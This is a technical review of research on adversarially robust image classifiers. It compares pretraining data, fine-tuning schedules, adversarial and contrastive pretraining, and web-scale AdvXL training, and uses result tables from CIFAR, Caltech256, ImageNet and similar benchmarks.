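| Linear probing | 0.2% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 48.2% |

CLIP weights gave no overall gain over ordinary ImageNet-1K weights. They did worse in nine of the twelve comparisons and did better by more than a point only with LoRA on Caltech256, where both networks had practically failed. The robust weights were best in every comparison. Hua and colleagues concluded that a small robust pretrained model is a better choice than a large ordinary one.

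The size of that advantage depends heavily on the fine-tuning method. With full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the robust starting weights were only 1.2 points ahead of the ordinary ones for ViT-B, and 7.3 points ahead for Swin-B, another vision transformer. Methods that update few weights can't build much robustness that the pretrained network lacks, and with them the gap is 20 points or more in most cases. The robust weights had already been adversarially trained on 1.28 million images, so the comparison does not hold total compute fixed.

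Training appears to have failed for some of the CLIP results on Caltech256. With LoRA, the network classified 4.86% of images correctly both with and without an attack, as would be expected if it gave nearly every image the same label. Because the network learned so little of the task, its accuracy is weak evidence about how useful its pretraining images were.

### Inherited robustness

With the robust weights, linear probing achieved the highest robust accuracy on Caltech256 of all six methods, although it changes the network the least. To find out why, Hua and colleagues fine-tuned the same robust networks on clean images only. Clean fine-tuning adds no robustness, so any robustness left afterward must come from pretraining. These are the results for Swin-B.

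| Dataset and method | Robust accuracy after clean fine-tuning | Robust accuracy after adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech256, linear probing | 47.1% | 54.5% |
| Caltech256, full fine-tuning | 0.2% | 49.1% |
| CIFAR-10, linear probing | 21.9% | 37.3% |
| CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning | 0.9% | 59.1% |

Of the 54.5 points that linear probing scored on Caltech256, 47.1 came from pretraining. Linear probing leaves the pretrained features unchanged, so a small change to the image still changes them only slightly, which is the case described by the theoretical bound on linear probes. Full fine-tuning on clean images removed almost all the robustness gained in pretraining, because its loss function does not penalise useful features that are easy to disturb. Adversarial fine-tuning then had to produce the robustness again.

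On CIFAR-10 the unchanged features fitted the task less well, and linear probing ended 22 points behind full fine-tuning. Hua and colleagues suggest predicting which method will do better from the percentage by which an ordinary linear probe's accuracy falls short of ordinary full fine-tuning's. For Swin-B this shortfall was 3% on Caltech256 and 8% on CIFAR-10. By the same calculation, linear probing with adversarial training was 11% ahead of full fine-tuning on Caltech256 and 37% behind on CIFAR-10. Across 51 models on five datasets, the two measures had a correlation of 0.90. This correlation overstates the strength of the evidence, because each point pairs one linear probe with one fully fine-tuned model and the same models recur in many pairs.

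Robust Linear Initialization has two stages. The first freezes a robust pretrained network and trains only a new final layer on perturbed images. The second starts adversarial fine-tuning with that layer instead of the usual random one. Starting with a trained final layer lets the rest of the network change less. In Hua and colleagues' search, the best learning rates for full fine-tuning were five to ten times smaller than with a random final layer.

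The tests of the method used Swin-B on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech256, CUB (200 species of bird) and Stanford Dogs (120 breeds). Averaged over those datasets and four fine-tuning methods, it raised accuracy under PGD by 2.44 points and clean accuracy by 3.88 points. The average gain under AutoAttack was 3.53 points, measured with a smaller perturbation radius for Caltech256, CUB and Stanford Dogs, which have larger images.

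The gains were very uneven. Full fine-tuning gained 6.2 points on average and bias tuning only 0.5. Much of the full fine-tuning gain came from Stanford Dogs, where robust accuracy rose from 24.8% to 45.6%. On the other four datasets, it gained between 0.5 and 6.3 points. Linear probing alone had already reached 45.5% on Stanford Dogs, so the full fine-tuning that followed added almost nothing. Stanford Dogs takes its photographs from ImageNet, which probably explains why features learned on ImageNet needed so little adjustment.

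Preparing the final layer with an ordinary clean linear probe takes less compute than preparing it with a robust one. Full fine-tuning from the clean layer achieved 52.9% on Caltech256, compared with 49.1% from a random layer and 55.4% from the robust one. More than half of the robust layer's gain over the random layer on this dataset therefore came from having a trained final layer of any kind.

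A better final layer does not help ordinary weights, because they have almost no robustness to preserve. In the same experiments, adversarial linear probes on ordinary or CLIP weights never got above 2% robust accuracy.

### Raising the perturbation gradually

Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, looked for a method that suits ordinary weights, since nearly all downloadable weights are ordinary. They fine-tuned six such networks on five small datasets, first with the usual procedure, which attacks every training image at the full radius from the first epoch.

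Many of the networks hardly learned the task. At ε = 4/255, ViT-B with ImageNet-1K weights ended with 6.4% clean accuracy on FGVC-Aircraft, a set of 100 similar aircraft types. Fine-tuning without perturbations starts to raise accuracy in the first epoch, but with perturbations the rise began around epoch 10 on Caltech256, epoch 25 on Stanford Cars (196 car models) and after epoch 30 on FGVC-Aircraft, out of 50 epochs. The later the rise began, the lower the final accuracy, with a correlation above 0.9. Ngnawé and colleagues think that strong perturbations distort the useful pretrained features before the network has adapted them to the new task.

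Their remedy is to start with clean images and raise the radius slowly. If ε* is the target radius and t the epoch, the radius in training is

- ε(t) = 0 for t < 12
- ε(t) = ε* · (t − 12)/25 for 12 ≤ t < 37
- ε(t) = ε* for t ≥ 37

With a target radius of 4/255, the schedule gives the attack a radius of 1.6/255 at epoch 22. At a target of 8/255, the schedule gave better robust accuracy than the fixed radius in 28 of 30 combinations of network and dataset. At 4/255, it gave better robust accuracy in 21 of the 30 and higher clean accuracy in all 30.

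The radius has to increase gradually. On Stanford Cars at 4/255, Swin-B reached 31.9% robust accuracy with a fixed radius and 43.2% with the standard schedule. Raising the radius between epochs 5 and 25 gave 48.6%. Jumping from zero to the full radius at epoch 12 gave 1.4%, and the network did not recover.

Similar ideas have worked in related settings. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* also raises the radius gradually, in adversarial training from scratch. Mo and colleagues weakened the attack at the start of training by blocking some of the gradients it uses, then restored it to full strength over the first several epochs. For ConViT-B, a transformer with some built-in preference for local patterns, this raised AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 34.2% to 49.2% with the same pretrained weights. For the plain ViT-B, it added only 0.6 points.

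### The dataset or the fine-tuning recipe

Among other networks, Ngnawé and colleagues tested two versions of ViT-B, one with ordinary ImageNet-1K weights and one with CLIP weights from LAION-2B, so their results provide a second test of Hua and colleagues' comparison. The table gives accuracy at ε = 4/255 under a ten-step attack.

| Dataset | ImageNet-1K, fixed radius | CLIP, fixed radius | ImageNet-1K, gradual | CLIP, gradual |
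|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGVC-Aircraft | 2.8% | 3.3% | 13.2% | 33.9% |
| Caltech256 | 41.6% | 15.5% | 41.7% | 46.6% |
| Stanford Cars | 4.9% | 3.0% | 19.1% | 58.6% |
| CUB | 15.1% | 3.6% | 23.6% | 35.7% |
| Stanford Dogs | 20.0% | 3.3% | 15.7% | 20.9% |

With a fixed radius, the ImageNet-1K weights were ahead on four of the five datasets, and by an average of 11 points over all five. With the gradual schedule, the CLIP weights were ahead on every dataset, by an average of 16 points. If each set of weights gets the recipe that suited it better, CLIP still leads on every dataset, but its lead on Stanford Dogs shrinks to 20.9% against 20.0%.

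The two groups' results can be compared directly on Caltech256 at 8/255, where both fine-tuned all the weights of a ViT-B. Hua and colleagues got 25.9% from ImageNet-1K weights and 5.3% from CLIP weights. Ngnawé and colleagues got a similar 19.5% and 7.3%, respectively, with a fixed radius, but 26.9% and 33.7% with the gradual schedule. CLIP's poor result on this dataset therefore came from the fine-tuning recipe, and isn't evidence that two billion images are no better than one million.

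The reversed result is less clearly evidence for dataset size, because CLIP weights also differ from ImageNet weights in their training objective, the number of samples seen and the images used. The content of the images may also matter more than their number, as a comparison using ConvNeXt-B suggests. The ordinary weights in that comparison came from training on ImageNet-21K (under the name ImageNet-22K) and then ImageNet-1K. With the gradual schedule at 4/255, CLIP weights from LAION-2B did better than the ordinary weights on FGVC-Aircraft (50.7% vs. 38.0%) and Stanford Cars (74.1% vs. 57.7%), but worse on Caltech256 (52.7% vs. 61.5%) and CUB (42.1% vs. 45.0%). Results on Stanford Dogs were nearly equal.

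One plausible reason is that web captions often name the model of a car or an aircraft, whereas ImageNet's labels are richer in animals and everyday objects. If so, a collection more than a hundred times larger would help only where it covers the target classes better. Relevance played a similar role in Carmon and colleagues' experiments, though nobody in this comparison varied it directly.

The null results for ImageNet-21K need a different explanation, because the training there did not fail. Singh and colleagues reached 46.7% to 49.6% from ImageNet-21K weights, close to what they achieved with the same recipe from ImageNet-1K weights. Mo and colleagues gained only a little by weakening the early attack on ViT-B, which suggests that their recipe was not limiting that network much. Both groups developed their settings around ImageNet-1K weights, so a recipe tuned for ImageNet-21K might produce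 a modest benefit, but a gain as large as the one for CLIP is much less likely. The two datasets share their source and much of their content, and the simplest explanation is that the additional images in ImageNet-21K add little to robustness.

Results with the gradual schedule also weaken the claim that robust starting weights are indispensable. Ngnawé and colleagues fine-tuned adversarially pretrained ImageNet networks on three of the datasets at 4/255. A fixed radius suited these weights better on most of the three. With it, ViT-B reached 43.3% on FGVC-Aircraft and 57.7% on Caltech256, about 10 points above CLIP weights with the gradual schedule. But on Stanford Cars, CLIP weights pretrained on two billion clean images and fine-tuned with the gradual schedule did better than weights adversarially pretrained on about one million images. The scores were 58.6% against 49.3% for ViT-B and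 74.1% against 68.4% for ConvNeXt-B.

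## Adversarial pretraining on small image benchmarks

The idea of starting from robust ImageNet weights dates to 2019 experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With adversarial pretraining, Hendrycks and colleagues reached 57.4% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 45.8% without pretraining. Most of that gain disappears if the network without pretraining stops training at its best point instead of continuing to the end. Later groups gained up to four points on CIFAR-10 by pretraining only on CIFAR-10's own images. Only one of these experiments varied the number of pretraining images, and the improvement was small enough to be chance.

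### The gain from perturbed ImageNet images

He, Girshick and Dollár argued in 2018 that pretraining only speeds up ordinary training, and that a network with random starting weights catches up if it trains for long enough. In response, Hendrycks and colleagues accepted this for clean accuracy but thought robustness might be different. Schmidt and colleagues had linked poor robustness to a shortage of data, and images from another dataset might make up part of the shortage.

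Their network was a WRN-28-10, a convolutional network with 28 layers that are ten times wider than usual. They shrank the ImageNet-1K images to CIFAR size for the adversarial pretraining. They then adversarially fine-tuned all the weights for five epochs with a learning rate of 0.001. Adversarial training from random weights took 100 epochs and started with a learning rate of 0.1. The table gives results under PGD-20 at ε = 8/255.

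| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 under attack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, from random weights | 87.3% | 45.8% | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Adversarial pretraining and fine-tuning | 87.1% | 57.4% | 59.2% | 33.5% |

Adversarial pretraining hardly changed clean accuracy on CIFAR images. On CIFAR-10, the pretrained network kept 66% of its correct answers under attack, while the network without pretraining kept 52%. In Singh and colleagues' experiments with standard pretraining, by contrast, higher clean accuracy accounted for half or more of the robustness gain in the two networks examined earlier.

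Some of the robustness came from the ImageNet features themselves. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained only the final layer on perturbed CIFAR images, the network reached 46.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 26.1% on CIFAR-100, slightly more than full adversarial training from random weights. Nern and colleagues later found that the features of a robust ImageNet network were far less robust on CIFAR-10, but they had to enlarge the CIFAR images because their network was trained on larger ones. Hendrycks and colleagues used ImageNet and CIFAR images of the same resolution, which may explain why their features transferred better.

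The pretraining images did not have to show the same kinds of objects as CIFAR-10. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the 153 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes that were related to CIFAR-10's and repeated the experiment with a smaller network. Robust accuracy fell by 1.04 points. This also removed about 15% of the images, so part of that small loss may come from having less data.

Relevance mattered much more when Carmon and colleagues added images to robust training. Replacing the selected images with random ones removed nearly all of the gain. The labels probably explain the difference. Their method gave every extra image one of the ten CIFAR-10 labels, which is wrong for most random images. In pretraining, a picture of a teapot keeps the label "teapot" and can still teach the network stable features.

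The type of attack used in pretraining also mattered. Hendrycks and colleagues used an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the network gives any wrong label. A targeted attack pushes the image towards one particular wrong label. They state that pretraining with a targeted attack gave no substantial robustness, as with pretraining without an attack, but they give no figures for the targeted attack.

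Stronger attacks lower the 57.4% accuracy somewhat. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered it by only 0.2 points. Marius Mosbach, who tested the network independently, combined 100 steps with 1,000 random restarts and got 52.9%, but he used only 1,000 test images, so the standard error is about 1.6 points. With AutoAttack on the full test set, Croce and Hein measured 54.9% on CIFAR-10 and 28.4% on CIFAR-100. The same test gave 44.0% for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, which had no pretraining. The pretrained network's lead of about 11 points over earlier work therefore holds under a stronger attack.

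### Overfitting in the baseline

The larger problem is the network without pretraining. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that adversarial training can run for too long. In ordinary training, extra epochs seldom do much harm, even after the network has memorised its training images. Rice and colleagues adversarially trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, cutting the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. Soon after the first cut, the network classified 56.8% of test images correctly under attack. It kept improving on the training images after that, but its test accuracy under attack fell to 48.6%.

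Clean accuracy rose slightly during this decline in robustness, from 86.1% to 86.6%. A researcher who tracked only clean accuracy would miss the decline, continue training, and end with a much less robust network.

The remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the weights from the epoch with the best robust accuracy. Rice and colleagues chose that epoch using the test set for most of their figures, which could inflate the results. When they instead chose it using 1,000 held-out training images for a smaller network, a pre-activation ResNet-18, test accuracy was only 0.2 points lower.

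The baseline in the pretraining experiment had overfitted. Hendrycks and colleagues report that, under attack, such networks classified 100% of their training images correctly but only 45.8% of the test images. The pretrained network was trained on the CIFAR images for only five epochs at a low learning rate, so it had little opportunity to memorise them. The next table adds the results of Rice and colleagues, who used a ten-step attack.

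| Training | CIFAR-10 under attack | CIFAR-100 under attack |
|---|---|---|
| From random weights (Hendrycks and colleagues) | 45.8% | 24.3% |
| From random weights, end of training (Rice and colleagues) | 48.6% | 21.4% |
| From random weights, best epoch (Rice and colleagues) | 56.8% | 28.1% |
| Adversarial pretraining on ImageNet (Hendrycks and colleagues) | 57.4% | 33.5% |

On CIFAR-10, early stopping closes nearly the whole gap to the pretrained network without extra images. Under the 20-step attack that Zhang and colleagues used for TRADES, the early-stopped network even scored 57.7%, slightly more than the pretrained one.

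Using AutoAttack, Croce and Hein measured 53.4% robust accuracy for a CIFAR-10 model from Rice and colleagues that was not pretrained, 1.5 points below the pretrained network. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of the difference is at most about 0.7 points, so the two networks probably differ in robustness. Pretraining may not be the only reason. Croce and Hein mostly tested models as released, and these two may also differ in size and training settings. Rice and colleagues found that larger networks were more robust at their best epoch. The 1.5-point gap is therefore only a rough estimate of how much pretraining on 1.28 million ImageNet images improved robustness.

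The CIFAR-100 comparison is harder to interpret. The pretrained network is 5.4 points ahead of the best epoch of training from random weights, but Rice and colleagues used the small ResNet-18 for this dataset. On CIFAR-10, the best epoch of ResNet-18 was 3.5 points below that of WRN-28-10, so network size could account for much of the difference.

Under AutoAttack, the CIFAR-100 gap appears to grow to 9.5 points, but the model that Croce and Hein tested may not have been the early-stopped one. Its 53.8% clean accuracy and 20.6% accuracy under a form of PGD are closer to the figures for Rice and colleagues' network at the end of training (54.1% and 21.4%) than at its best epoch (52.7% and 28.1%). Pretraining may well help more on CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class, but these figures can't show how much more.

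A larger dataset doesn't prevent this kind of overfitting. Rice and colleagues continued adversarially training a publicly released robust ImageNet network. Its accuracy under attack at ε = 4/255 peaked at 37.3% and then dropped to an average of 14.5%, with large swings between epochs.

Adding data to the robust training itself did improve on early stopping alone. With Carmon and colleagues' 500,000 pseudo-labelled images, the ResNet-18 reached 59.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at its best epoch, compared with 53.3% without them. Penalties on large weights and two kinds of augmentation improved the best epoch by no more than 0.4 points. Part of the 6.5-point gain is probably luck, because robust accuracy with the extra images varied widely from epoch to epoch and Rice and colleagues picked the best one. The average over the last five epochs was 52.9%.

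### Pretraining tasks without labels

ImageNet pretraining adds outside images and an extra phase of training at the same time. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness*, largely separated the two by using the CIFAR-10 training images for both pretraining and fine-tuning. Their pretraining used three self-supervised tasks:

- Selfie hides patches of an image, and the network has to choose the right patch for each gap.
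- Rotation turns the image by a multiple of 90 degrees, and the network has to name the angle.
- Jigsaw cuts the image into pieces and shuffles them, and the network has to identify the order.

The adversarial version of each task runs PGD against the task's own loss, for example to make the network misjudge the angle. After pretraining, the first three blocks of a ResNet-50 kept their learned weights, and the remaining layers started with random weights. Chen and colleagues combined clean and adversarial versions of pretraining and fine-tuning. In the table, "later layers" means the three pretrained blocks stayed fixed. The figures are accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20.

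| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Selfie | Rotation | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All layers, adversarial | 47.22% | 47.22% | 47.22% |
| Standard | All layers, adversarial | 50.42% | 50.95% | 50.94% |
| Adversarial | All layers, adversarial | 51.05% | 50.40% | 49.61% |
| Adversarial | Later layers, adversarial | 37.65% | 45.10% | 32.59% |
| Adversarial | Later layers, clean | 6.30% | 18.22% | 2.68% |
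| Adversarial | All layers, clean | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Full adversarial fine-tuning contributed by far the most to robustness. Without it, the best result was 45.1%, and fine-tuning all layers on clean images left no robustness. Hua and colleagues later saw nearly the same loss of robustness in their robust ImageNet networks.

With full adversarial fine-tuning, perturbing the images in pretraining made no consistent difference. Compared with standard pretraining, it changed robust accuracy by +0.6 points for Selfie, −0.6 for Rotation and −1.3 for Jigsaw. Chen and colleagues also tried pretraining with random noise added to the images instead of an attack. After full adversarial fine-tuning, those networks scored between 50.2% and 51.3%, about the same as the others.

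Chen and colleagues conclude that adversarial pretraining mainly speeds up fine-tuning. The network without pretraining needed 99 epochs of fine-tuning, and the adversarially pretrained ones needed 46 to 50. Standard pretraining saved almost as much time, since those networks needed 45 to 60 epochs.

The gain of 2.4 to 3.8 points over random weights may be partly due to overfitting. Chen and colleagues chose the epoch with the highest clean accuracy, which can keep rising while robust accuracy falls. For the network without pretraining, this was epoch 99 of 100, long after the learning rate cuts at epochs 30 and 50, while the pretrained networks came from much earlier epochs. The comparison between standard and adversarial pretraining is less affected because the chosen epochs were similar for both.

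A separate pretraining phase was not clearly better than training on rotation prediction and classification together, as Hendrycks and colleagues had done in another 2019 paper. Compared with that method, Chen and colleagues' two-stage version had 2.0 points higher clean accuracy but 0.7 points lower robust accuracy under PGD. Its accuracy was also 1.0 to 6.5 points higher against each of 12 attacks of types that neither network was trained on.

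### Contrastive pretraining under attack

Contrastive learning is a more effective kind of self-supervision, and its aim is closer to robustness. The program makes two versions of an image by random cropping and colour changes. The network has to give the two versions similar representations, and different ones from those of other images. For one version, the loss is

−log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ) ) ]

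where s⁺ is the similarity to the other version of the same image, each s⁻ is the similarity to a different image, and the constant τ sets how strongly differences in similarity count. Suppose τ = 0.5 and there is only one other image. With s⁺ = 0.8 and s⁻ = 0.2, the loss is about 0.26. If a perturbation changes the similarities to 0.3 and 0.6, the image now resembles the wrong one and the loss rises to about 1.04. An attacker can search for such a perturbation with PGD and needs no label to do so.

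Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, tried three ways of using this attack. The first perturbed both versions of each image, and the second perturbed only one. The third used two pairs of versions, one with both perturbed and one with neither, and added their losses. They pretrained a ResNet-18 for 1,000 epochs, then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 with the TRADES loss, for 25 epochs by default. They kept the model from the epoch with the highest robust accuracy on held-out images, which guards against the overfitting that Rice and colleagues described.

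| Pretraining | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.90% | 49.36% |
| Contrastive, no attack | 81.57% | 49.97% |
| Both versions perturbed | 78.68% | 50.12% |
| One version perturbed | 80.82% | 52.11% |
| One clean pair and one perturbed pair | 82.19% | 52.82% |

The best method gained 3.5 points over starting from random weights, while contrastive pretraining without an attack gained only 0.6. On CIFAR-100, the best method raised robust accuracy from 23.1% to 28.3%. The gain was smaller for a larger network, WRN-34-10, whose robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 55.5% to 56.7%.

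Much of the improvement depends on Jiang and colleagues' use of separate batch normalisation settings for clean and perturbed images. Batch normalisation layers rescale a network's features by their typical average and spread, which differ between the two kinds of image. With shared settings, the best method's score under attack fell from 52.8% to 40.1%, well below that of the network without pretraining.

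The networks without pretraining were also fairly weak. Using early stopping and no pretraining, Rice and colleagues trained a similar ResNet-18 that reached 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and 28.1% on CIFAR-100, compared with 52.8% and 28.3% for Jiang and colleagues' pretrained networks. Their WRN-28-10 reached 56.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 56.7% for the corresponding pretrained network. The two groups used different training recipes and their attacks may not have been equally strong, so differences of half a point mean little. But good training from random weights appears to have matched contrastive pretraining in all three cases.

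Pretraining did make fine-tuning much faster. The pretrained ResNet-18 reached 47.4% robust accuracy on validation images after one epoch, and the randomly initialised one took 74 more epochs to reach the same accuracy. The 1,000 epochs of pretraining, each with a five-step attack, used far more computation than this saved, so the approach reduces total computation only if many fine-tuning runs share the same pretrained weights.

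Jiang and colleagues found a clear advantage for adversarial over standard pretraining, whereas Chen and colleagues found none. The length of fine-tuning may explain part of the difference. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned for 25 epochs, and Chen and colleagues for up to 100. With longer fine-tuning, weights from standard pretraining have more time to become robust, while those from adversarial pretraining may lose more of their initial robustness. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned for five epochs, which would leave standard weights hardly any time to become robust. This fits their remark that pretraining without an attack did not work. The explanation is tentative because the experiments also differ in their pretraining tasks, networks and rules for choosing an epoch.

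Kim, Tack and Hwang independently developed a similar label-free attack in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020). They report that adversarial fine-tuning with labels made their network more robust than contrastive training alone did. This comparison measures what fine-tuning adds after pretraining, and the result agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that the fine-tuning stage is important.

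Contrastive pretraining helped most when labels were scarce. Jiang and colleagues kept the labels of only 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, about 500, and used a classifier to pseudo-label the rest for self-training. Starting both this classifier and the robust training from their pretrained weights raised robust accuracy from 30.5% to 50.7%. The pretrained classifier labelled 86.7% of the training images correctly, compared with 37.7% without pretraining. With 10% of the labels, the gain in robust accuracy was only 0.7 points. Pretraining had made up for missing labels on images that were already in the training set. Ordinary contrastive learning also works with few labels, so adversarial examples in pretraining may not have been necessary for this benefit.

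### Five times as many pretraining images

Chen and colleagues ran the only direct test of dataset size in this group of experiments. They drew sets of 30,000, 50,000 and 150,000 images of CIFAR-10's ten classes from the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset. They pretrained adversarially on each set, then fine-tuned on perturbed CIFAR-10 images.

| Pretraining images | All layers fine-tuned, under attack | Later layers fine-tuned, under attack | Later layers fine-tuned, clean |
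|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 49.64% | 30.00% | 65.65% |
| 50,000 | 49.66% | 30.42% | 66.87% |
| 150,000 | 50.61% | 30.24% | 67.73% |

With full fine-tuning, robust accuracy rose by 0.97 points from the smallest set to the largest, and nearly all of the increase came between the two largest sets. Chen and colleagues describe this as steady growth in line with the theory of Schmidt and colleagues. They suggest that more unlabelled images could further improve the results at almost no cost.

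The evidence for that is weak, because a gain of 0.97 points could easily arise by chance. The standard error of the difference is again up to about 0.7 points, not counting variation from retraining. The choice of pretraining task had a larger effect, with results ranging from 49.6% to 51.1% across the three tasks when the pretraining images came from CIFAR-10 itself.

The results with fixed pretrained blocks are more informative about the features. Clean accuracy rose by 2.1 points as the pretraining set grew, while robust accuracy stayed at about 30%. More images seem to have made the features better for recognising objects but no more stable under attack. The largest set was only about an eighth the size of ImageNet-1K, so much larger sets could still bring a benefit that was too small to detect over this range.

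## Adversarial pretraining on web-scale data

Wang and colleagues extended adversarial pretraining to about 1.3 billion images, and robust accuracy on ImageNet rose with each larger dataset. However, the gain was small in the one comparison that changed only the dataset. The larger gains at web scale came from runs that also trained for longer and learned from captions instead of labels. Later experiments on other kinds of image encoder give mixed evidence on whether more adversarial training data helps.

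### A long, cheap stage and a short, expensive one

Adversarial training on a billion images would normally take far too much computation. The cost of each image depends mainly on how many patches the network has to process and how many steps the attack takes. Wang and colleagues keep both low for most of the training. Their method, AdvXL, trains a vision transformer in two stages:

- Pretraining uses images shrunk to 112 × 112 pixels and a PGD attack with a single step of 4/255.
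- Fine-tuning uses images of 224 × 224 pixels and three attack steps, for a much shorter time.

Each image takes about eight times as much compute in fine-tuning as in pretraining. ViT-B divides the 224-pixel images used in fine-tuning into 196 patches, compared with 49 for the 112-pixel images used in pretraining. Fine-tuning also takes four passes through the network, for three attack steps and a weight update, while pretraining takes two, for one attack step and an update. On ImageNet-1K, with 256 million pretraining samples and 38.4 million fine-tuning samples, the two stages use roughly the same amount of compute. In the run on DataComp-1B, which has 5.12 billion pretraining samples, fine-tuning adds only about 7% to the compute used in pretraining. Wang and colleagues estimate that full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times as much compute.

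They compared ways of shortening the input during pretraining, using ViT-B on ImageNet-1K. Every row in the table includes the full-size fine-tuning stage, and accuracy under attack is measured with PGD-20 at ε = 4/255.

| Input during pretraining | Relative compute | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full size, 224 pixels | 1 | 75.5% | 54.5% |
| Shrunk to 160 pixels | 0.5 | 74.7% | 53.9% |
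| Shrunk to 112 pixels | 0.25 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Shrunk to 96 pixels | 0.18 | 70.0% | 49.9% |
| One block of patches, 75% removed | 0.25 | 70.6% | 49.3% |
| Random patches, 75% removed | 0.25 | 67.3% | 46.5% |

Shrinking images to 112 pixels cuts computation by a factor of four and lowers robust accuracy by 2 points. Removing three quarters of the patches cuts computation by the same amount but lowers robust accuracy by 5 to 8 points, presumably because it discards whole parts of the scene.

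A weak attack is enough in pretraining. Pretraining with one, two or three attack steps gave robust accuracy of 52.5%, 52.6% and 52.5% after fine-tuning. Attack strength matters more in fine-tuning, where one step gave 50.6% and three gave 52.5%.

Fine-tuning also adds much of the final robustness. After pretraining alone at 112 pixels, ViT-B scored 39.3% under PGD-20, and fine-tuning raised this to 52.5%. Fine-tuning with a one-step attack already gave 50.6%, so most of the 13.2-point gain came from larger images and further training, not from the stronger attack. Wang and colleagues report that using the same computation for longer pretraining worked significantly less well, but they give no figures. The length of fine-tuning is slightly unclear, because they specify 20 epochs in their ablations but list 38.4 million samples, or 30 epochs of ImageNet-1K, in their scaling table for what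 seems to be the same model.

### Captions in place of labels

Adversarial pretraining on ImageNet can use the ordinary classification loss. For the two web collections, Wang and colleagues compare the image network's output with the output of a text encoder, a network that processes the captions. Let sᵢⱼ be the similarity between image i and caption j in a batch of n pairs. The loss is

−(1/2n) Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ/τ) ) ]

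The first logarithm is high when image i is closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch, and the second is high when caption i is closer to its own image than to the other images. The program also learns τ, which was a constant in the contrastive loss without text. PGD perturbs the images to raise the loss, for example by moving a picture of a dog closer to another picture's caption about a truck. The program then adjusts the image network to lower the loss on the perturbed images. The text encoder's weights stay frozen, so the captions remain fixed targets and the text side adds little computation.

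AdvXL's text encoder had already been trained on web images and captions before AdvXL began. It comes from CLIPA, an earlier project that reduced the compute needed to train CLIP. The encoder's size made almost no difference. Under PGD-20, a ViT-L pretrained on LAION-400M scored 62.2% with the base encoder, 62.2% with the large one and 62.3% with the huge one. Wang and colleagues did not vary the encoder's training data, so their results can't show how much of the robustness depends on that data.

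The web runs also use ImageNet-1K. Wang and colleagues list both DataComp-1B and ImageNet-1K as training data for their released DataComp-1B weights, and the 38.4 million fine-tuning samples equal about 30 passes through ImageNet-1K. The runs therefore differ in their pretraining but apparently end with the same adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K, the target dataset, which may reduce some of the differences between pretraining sets.

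### Which steps change only the data

The scaling runs vary the network, the dataset and the length of pretraining. ViT-L and ViT-H are larger versions of ViT-B. The last column gives accuracy on ImageNet under PGD-20 at ε = 4/255.

| Network | Pretraining data | Samples seen | Passes through the data | Clean accuracy | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet-1K | 256 million | 200 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
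| ViT-L | ImageNet-1K | 256 million | 200 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-1K | 256 million | 200 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | about 20 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | about 60 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | about 60 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | about 6 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | about 4 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

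Most pairs of rows differ in more than one way. The ViT-H runs use two attack steps in pretraining instead of one, and those on the two larger datasets also use smaller images, 84 pixels a side. The next table lists what changes in each comparison.

| Comparison | What changes | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B to ViT-L on ImageNet-1K | network | 2.2 |
| ViT-L from ImageNet-1K to ImageNet-21K | dataset | 1.4 |
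| ViT-L on ImageNet-21K, 256 to 789 million samples | length | 2.2 |
| ViT-L to ViT-H on ImageNet-1K | network, attack steps | 0.2 |
| ViT-L to ViT-H on ImageNet-21K | network, attack steps, image size | 2.2 |
| ViT-L from ImageNet-21K to LAION-400M | dataset, length, labels to captions | 3.9 |
| ViT-H from ImageNet-21K to DataComp-1B | dataset, length, labels to captions | 7.7 |

The paper's text reports a gain of 1.8 points from ViT-B to ViT-L, but its table reports 2.2. Clean accuracy rose by 1.8 points, so the text probably repeats that figure by mistake.

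The 1.4-point gain from ImageNet-21K is the clearest evidence that a larger adversarial pretraining set helps. Wang and colleagues use the 5,000-image subset only for AutoAttack, so the PGD-20 figures presumably come from all 50,000 validation images. In that case, the standard error of the difference is at most 0.3 points, and sampling error can't explain the gain. Variation between training runs could explain part of it, since each setting has a single result. Singh and colleagues found no measurable gain from the same increase in standard pretraining data. This difference fits the idea that added images help more when training perturbs them, though the two groups used different networks and training recipes.

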